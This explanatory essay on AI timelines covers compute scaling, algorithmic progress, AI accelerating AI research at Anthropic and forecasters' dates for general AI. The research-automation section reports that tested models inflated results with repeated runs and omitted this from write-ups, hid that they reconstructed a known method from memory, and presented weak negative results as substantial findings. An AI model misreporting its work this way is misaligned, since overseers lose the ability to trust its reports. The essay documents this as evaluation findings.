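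Ord replies that cheaper training doesn't change the relationship between compute and quality. If each step in quality needs exponentially more compute, it still will after a year of research has cut the starting amount to a third. But he doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. There was a lot of room to increase compute, and a system that could do half of the world's work would justify enormous spending. The value of AI might also rise much faster than its technical scores, because customers pay for finished jobs, and a model that makes slightly fewer errors may be able to finish a job that the previous model always failed to finish.

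The paradox therefore supports the claim that progress per unit of compute is poor on most technical measures. But a timeline depends on progress per year, and we can infer little about that from the paradox as long as compute keeps growing.

### Where better algorithms come from

If money for chips ran out, better algorithms might keep AI improving at a good pace, depending on how much algorithmic progress can continue without more compute. One study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

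The researchers began with a small transformer, changed one component at a time, such as the training algorithm or the way the network represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes saved less than half of the compute. Together, these changes and the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped.

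The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at an easy error target to about 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, they estimated that an early type of transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Balancing model size and data according to the Chinchilla finding added another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. These two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms so that successive multipliers can be added.

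Their reconstruction comes to 3,360 times in total, so part of the 22,000 remains unexplained. Better data may account for some of it. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla, so the result for large models depends on extending a fitted line a long way. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, so we can't tell from it whether the progress behind the recent rise in the ECI depends on scale in the same way.

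If the result holds, it counts against Ord's claim that better algorithms leave the scaling relationship unchanged, because transformers get more out of each increase in compute than LSTMs did. But it also means that developers would have gained much less from the transformer if they had not kept buying chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress too. A company with little compute may not recognise the next invention like the transformer, because the invention's advantage would look modest in small experiments.

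Compute limits would also hamper research by limiting experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models. The rest went to experiments and other work that did not end up in a released model.

### If the inputs stop growing

Timelines depend most on how long spending and compute can keep growing. Progress that depends on multiplying these inputs will slow when companies can no longer multiply them, even if every dollar so far has been well spent.

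The estimates of Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much it would slow. They find that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (2.72). If better algorithms are worth as much as the compute they save, the yearly gain is

6.5 × (ln *c* + ln *a*)

where *c* and *a* are the factors by which compute and algorithmic efficiency grow in a year.

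| Growth of training compute | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 17.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.1 |
| 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.2 |
| None | 3-fold | 7.1 |
| None | 1.5-fold | 2.6 |

Actual progress of 14 points a year falls between the top two rows, so the formula fits recent progress fairly well. The row with 1.6-fold growth is the case where companies stop adding chips but keep replacing old ones with better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the chips in leading machines became 1.6 times as fast each year, while the number of chips also grew 1.6-fold.

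If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving as before, progress would fall to half its recent speed, which is still slightly faster than the 6 points a year of models without reasoning. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly, for the reasons Gundlach and colleagues give. At the 1.5-fold growth estimated for small models (last row), a gain that now takes one year would take more than five.

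### How close are the limits?

The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours (2025) expects bottlenecks by 2030, possibly sooner, and thinks progress could then slow seriously if general AI hasn't arrived. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that companies could probably overcome the limits that compute, power and data place on scaling through 2030. The two views are compatible, since inputs could grow until about 2030 and then run into limits.

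Growth can't go on for much longer than that. Anthropic is spending about $40 billion a year on compute. If that quadrupled every year, it would reach $10 trillion a year by late 2030, about a third of the present US economy. Only a company whose products had made the economy far larger could afford that. Cunningham and colleagues mention the same worry, that AI developers might "run out of GDP".

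The supply of chips also limits how fast a company's compute can grow. If its compute grows fourfold a year while the world's new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the company must take a larger share of the world's chips each year. A company that starts with a tenth would need them all within five years. It could postpone this by moving chips from serving customers to training, but it needs revenue from those customers to pay for chips.

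According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. Starting from one gigawatt, four more years of growth at this rate would lead to a 28-gigawatt data centre, which would cost about $1 trillion at today's prices. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but they still need the electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

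There were already some signs of strain in 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Todd found that rental prices for chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months early in 2026. This suggests that demand has outrun supply, but also that customers keep finding more uses for the chips they rent.

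Other data suggest that a hard limit is not close. Epoch AI also studied Anthropic's financing and concluded that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to its expansion. Bogaart and colleagues report some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Companies are also getting more out of their hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

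The growth of new capacity has already dropped from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, but AI progress has not slowed. After September 2024, the ECI rose more than twice as fast as it had for models without reasoning. This weakens any simple link between chip supply and progress, though the cause may be temporary. Developers had spent little compute on training models to reason, so they could increase it very quickly at first. Once that training takes up a large share of total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

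When a limit begins matters as much as how severe it is. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year until the end of 2030, it will reach about 230, a further gain of over 55 points. That is more than the 48-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Limits that begin in 2030 would delay general AI only if it requires a score above about 230. Nobody knows what score general AI would have, or whether a system with a high average would have abilities such as learning on the job.

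However, if progress slows to half its speed in 2030, the chance of general AI arriving in any given year should drop at about the same time, and if it has not arrived by then, it could take much longer. The drop need not be permanent. Ord argues that the inefficiency of present methods suggests that better ones exist, since people reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet. If someone found such a method after spending had levelled off, they could run it on the data centres that companies had already built.

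## Can AI speed up the research that is still needed?

People who expect a long wait because automating work is hard today assume that research will continue at about its past pace. That may be wrong if AI takes over part of the research. Suppose the remaining work on general AI would take today's researchers 20 years. If AI made them twice as fast from now on, the work would take ten years. If their speed doubled every two years, it would take about six. General AI could therefore be close even though current systems fail at most professional projects, as long as AI gets good at AI research before it gets good at everything else.

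There is some reason to expect that order, because AI research involves a lot of programming and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. There is less evidence about how well it chooses ideas, because most benchmarks test software engineering, as Chan and colleagues point out.

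### When better AI makes AI research faster

The law of research productivity, *g* = *θ* × *R*^(*λ*) × *A*^(−*β*), gives the growth rate *g* of a technology from the research effort *R* and the level *A* that the technology has reached. Until recently, AI companies could increase *R* only by hiring people and buying chips. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms. When the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run about twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in step with *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

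*g* = *θ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is greater than *β*, the growth rate rises as the algorithms improve, so progress accelerates. If the two are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the work, because the problems get harder faster than the number of AI researchers grows. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year:

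| *λ* − *β* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |

In the top row, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 3.4 years. That is impossible, so something would have to stop the acceleration before then.

The available estimates do not settle which row applies. In Cunningham and colleagues' main figures, each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency, which makes *λ* equal to *β*, exactly on the border. The estimates they cite range from about a third of a doubling to two doublings, well to either side of that border.

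Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote that paper, discuss it in a note for METR (2026). They say the most uncertain part of their calculation is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others use it only when that help is enough to make progress accelerate or make people unnecessary.

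### METR's assessment of Anthropic

People still do much of the research at AI companies, so the question for now is how much AI speeds them up. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could see scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

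METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

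When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Adding the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these models' scores rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. With only the public models, one could still argue that it was.

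METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI.

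Outsiders cannot check that 80%. METR states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it could help other AI developers progress faster. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published benchmark analysis supports the claim that progress sped up, but readers have to trust METR's judgment that AI is the main cause.

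There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic's models are approaching the highest possible scores on its benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and later declined an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect their hopes or assumptions.

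The acceleration may have begun to matter months before METR published. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why researchers' own estimates are weak evidence

Asking researchers how much AI helps them gives unreliable answers, though it is much easier than spending 11 weeks at a company. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, which argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".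 METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

Surveys can also exaggerate how much AI helps. Todd cites Anthropic surveys in which staff estimated that AI made them about twice as productive, and later four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the later figure to mean that AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour, and calls that very unlikely.

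Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa suggests this may be because AI writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose, and because much of the extra code is for minor tools that nobody would have bothered to write before.

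An earlier METR experiment, from 2025, shows that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up. Experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer models do seem to speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but by then METR no longer considered this kind of trial reliable.

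### Tests of AI researchers working alone

When AI does a whole research project on its own, it performs much worse than METR's assessment might suggest. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can make a discovery that people have already made but the model has never seen. For the first version, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI training chips, cut off their internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

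GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods after similar training time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying known methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up.

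Epoch AI then tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, but did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Having the right idea was not enough for either model to match the original.

This comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose SDPO after human researchers had already succeeded with it. Nobody gave human researchers the same task and budget, and most of their attempts would presumably fail too. One technique is also a very small sample.

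Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

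They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small, handpicked or artificial datasets, found that the ideas didn't work, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

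As instructed, the agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The reviewers never recommended acceptance through dozens of revisions. The agents responded by adding caveats and continued with the same unpromising approach.

The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this risk because ordinary peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. The researchers also reran one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures occurred.

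Agents that choose their own questions have a similar weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that produced five complete papers this way. AI reviewers judged them good or borderline for a small workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty.

AI does far better when it only has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran the experiments. The model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, which roughly means it needed less than half the compute for the same result. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since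 December 2025.

### How all of these results can be true

METR took its measurements at Anthropic, where AI helps people, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested AI working alone. A researcher at Anthropic can choose a worthwhile question, leave the engineering to agents and stop them when an approach isn't working. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did well at the engineering but badly at the work the researcher would have done. METR also found that AI by itself cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some of Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

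TasteVal asked the model to find an efficient way to answer a question that someone had already chosen. A model can be good at this and still misjudge whether a question is worth asking or whether its evidence is strong enough to publish. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in the failed projects. If efficiency doubles every three months, results from the summer may already be somewhat out of date.

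An unreliable agent can save a researcher time if checking its work is quick. Suppose each project an agent finishes takes an expert one day to check and saves ten days if it is good. If two projects in ten are good, the expert spends ten days checking and saves 20. If one in 20 is good, the expert spends 20 days checking and saves ten. Misleading write-ups like those Epoch AI found make checking slower, so they reduce the value of AI help even when people catch them.

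Progress may also have sped up mainly on the kind of task that METR's benchmarks measure. Evidence from outside the AI companies is mixed. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares rates of public discovery before and after AI began to help. By August 2026, people were finding software security flaws much faster. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, but improvements to algorithms and other optimisations had not sped up dramatically. The companies may be keeping discoveries secret, so this is weak evidence about the pace of their own research.

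### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

The most common objection to a large speed-up is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for a two-week training run to finish.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from using more training compute and from improving algorithms. If each supplies half, and compute grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally in improving algorithms, so quadrupling labour only doubles the rate of improvement. On that assumption, researchers would have to work four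 to nine times as fast.

The required speed-up also grows over time. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so companies need more and more research effort to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff have informally reported a similar figure, 12 times, but such reports have not been very reliable.

In July, Kwa guessed that researchers would need to work only about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace of research and development. This estimate is closer to Cotra's than it looks, because it does not count gains from additional compute. By Cotra's rule, researchers working 3.5 times as fast would improve algorithms 1.9 times as fast.

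All these estimates depend on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If labour *L* and compute *C* are equally important at the start, a standard formula for research effort is

*R* = (½*L*^(*ρ*) + ½*C*^(*ρ*))^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Both inputs start at 1. At an elasticity of zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra chips. At 1, the formula becomes Cotra's square-root rule. If compute stays fixed, research effort grows as follows:

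| Elasticity (*σ*) | With ten times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | no limit |

Attempts to measure the elasticity have given contradictory answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their main model gave about 2.6, which means labour can largely replace compute. Another model, which allowed for the growing cost of experiments on the largest AI models, gave roughly zero. The companies expanded their staff and computing power together during this period, so it is hard to tell from the data what would happen if labour grew tenfold and compute didn't.

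METR's assessment gives some indirect evidence against a very low elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. If algorithms then improved twice as fast, and they account for half of overall progress, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. METR's central figures imply that AI is already making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty, and an elasticity of 0.8 would fit the figures about as well as 1.

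Companies can also get more out of the chips they have. If a model chooses experiments as efficiently as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, the effect is much like buying more chips. Researchers can also test ideas on small models, though Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at large scale. Companies are still adding computing power quickly, so for now they do not have to replace it with labour. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so using more of them may leave a company less compute for experiments.

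Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

Compute matters even more if progress is to keep accelerating after companies stop adding chips. Suppose AI supplies all the labour, labour and compute count equally, and compute is fixed. Only half of the effort then grows with *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *θ* × *A*^(*λ*/2 − *β*). Progress therefore accelerates only if *λ* is more than twice *β*. Only the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, at which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, barely meets this condition. At their central estimate, progress would slow down.

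### The slowest step

Even with unlimited chips, the work that AI cannot do may hold up the rest. If AI makes a share *f* of a researcher's work *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Speeding up 80% of the work 20-fold makes the researcher about four times as fast, and no improvement in that 80% can bring the figure above five. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to eliminate at least 90% of the hours. This makes Cotra's guess look high, given how poorly agents still judge which directions to pursue, but it is possible if those judgments take up little of a researcher's time.

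The share of research work that needs humans can also change. When programming takes little time, a researcher can try ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. AI may also take over more of the remaining steps, which would quickly raise the maximum speedup. Reducing the human share from 20% to 10% raises the maximum from 5 times to 10 times, and reducing it to 1% raises the maximum to 100 times.

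How much AI shortens the wait for general AI also depends on which kind of research it speeds up. Whitfill and Cunningham note that models may get better at improving algorithms or doing research without improving as much at other things. Doubling the rate of breakthroughs would make a short wait much more likely, but METR estimated a doubling only in the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, and nobody has shown that breakthroughs are coming twice as often. Models did badly on InnovationEval, the closest thing to a direct test. If AI helps mainly with engineering, it would shorten the time between a discovery and a working system, but the discovery itself might take nearly as long as before.

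## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasters' dates for general AI range from 2027 to after 2050, partly because they disagree about whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that builds mathematical models of AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the group's latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

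Larger groups expect general AI to take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting political events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Forecasts from prediction markets fall in between, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

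| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Prediction markets | Early 2026 | General AI, variously defined | 2030s |
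| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | General AI as LEAP defines it | Median 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | General AI as LEAP defines it | Median 2050 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |

These events differ in what they require. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good enough at AI research that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks could do all white-collar work, which is more than cognitive general AI requires. Both AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. LEAP's general AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

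The LEAP dates are also conditional, because the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that general AI exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The median expert considered agreement by then 80% likely. An expert with these views gives general AI only a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance by about 2057.

Forecasters expect easier targets to be met much sooner. Mertens and colleagues expect that, if recent trends persist, frontier models will complete most text-based work tasks with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. A LEAP expert could accept this and still forecast 2050 for a harder target, because the 2030 forecast covers only text-based tasks and counts work of minimally sufficient quality as a success.

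Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

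### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

Most of the group's methods extend a trend in how much AI already helps AI companies. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, favoured one based on programming. Suppose AI makes a company's programmers *u* times as fast, and the extra speed, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months. The wait until they are *U* times as fast is

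*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, guessed that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast (*u* = 2) and that the extra speed doubles every five months (*d*). He set *U*, the speedup at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, at 20. The formula then gives a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The wait is 33 months if AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in a METR study, and 42 months if *u* is 2 but the extra speed takes ten months to double.

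The group combined this method with extrapolations of revenue and time horizons. Kokotajlo's overall median forecast for when programming would be automated was November 2027, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would not happen until after October 2070.

METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

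However, the 1.7 is uncertain and would be only about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range. When a model and a rough measurement disagree this much, the measurement may be wrong as well as the model.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have changed their minds before. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past median dates for general AI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

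| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025, the medians moved later, partly because the authors corrected their model and partly because METR had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In April 2026, the medians moved earlier because time horizons were doubling faster than the authors had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed to fully automate programming from three years to one.

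It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but the direction of the change should not be predictable. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. Lifland's median moved earlier at every recorded revision from 2021 to April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly to new evidence. Since then it has moved both earlier and later.

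### The case for waiting decades

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that general AI is far away. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work, which is roughly what cognitive general AI could do. He put the chance of this happening within ten years at about 30%.

Erdil's main evidence was revenue. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide, so he took that as the revenue of an industry that had automated them all. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's sales kept multiplying at their recent rate, they would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since 2023, NVIDIA's sales had grown by about the same amount each quarter rather than by a constant percentage. Fast-growing industries also tend to slow down. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every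 year in the 1990s, but its growth slowed tenfold after the crash. Erdil thought it most plausible that the growth rate of AI revenue would fall by about 30% each time that revenue doubled.

A slowdown of that size makes a large difference. Suppose revenue has to double seven times, and the first doubling takes a year. All seven doublings would take seven years at a constant growth rate, but 26 years if the rate fell by 30% after each one.

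So far, revenue growth has sped up instead. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in $105 billion a year, which would have to double 7.6 times to reach $20 trillion. At the 2025 growth rate of 4.7-fold a year, that would take about three and a half years. It would take six years if the growth rate fell by 15% with each doubling, and almost 15 years if it fell by Erdil's 30%. Erdil wrote that any slowdown would mean a wait of decades, but at today's growth rate a mild one would not.

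He also doubted that AI could suddenly accelerate by improving its own software, because research jobs are messier than programming tests, experiments need chips, and many new algorithms help only at large scale. He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't contradict him, since a doubling of the overall pace is much less than a tenfold speedup, and computing power was growing fast at the time.

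Erdil's remaining argument is about the number of chips. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at online research. Since their advantage is smallest on the most recently automated tasks, he expected AI to need at least as much computation as the brains of the workers it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips had roughly a two-thousandth of the computing power he estimated for all human brains. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it recently has, it would reach his estimate in about eight years, but spending would have to keep growing rapidly too.

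Erdil does not doubt that AI will eventually automate the economy. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

Some sceptics are far more certain. One contributor to an online forum wrote in October 2025 that the chance of general AI within seven years was significantly less than 0.1%. The contributor argued that language models mostly memorise and cannot cope with anything really new, so general AI needs a different approach, which nobody has found and which would take more than seven years to develop. A commenter replied that language models themselves had gone from a few obscure papers in 2018 to passing PhD-level exams in 2025. The sceptic answered that the models still weren't general AI after those seven years.

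Some of the sceptic's evidence is already out of date. When the sceptic wrote, the best models scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and a year later one scored 95.8%. The forecast runs until 2032 and may well come true, but the 0.1% figure in it is hard to justify. The sceptic was "upwards of 95%" confident that the chance was below 0.1%. If the chance is, say, 10% in the other 5% of cases, those cases alone add half a percentage point to the overall chance, five times the stated limit.

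In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI's effects to take decades, because companies must turn models into products, and people and institutions must then change how they work. Safety rules slow this down further where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise factories' output because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

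Most of their argument is about the effects of AI, so it could be right even if general AI arrived in 2028. The argument implies that general AI itself will arrive later only where AI has to learn from practical experience. For example, if hospitals adopt AI slowly, developers will be slow to find out what it gets wrong there.

### Predictions whose dates have passed

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. All three were wrong. More recently, forecasts of driverless cars around 2020 were also overconfident.

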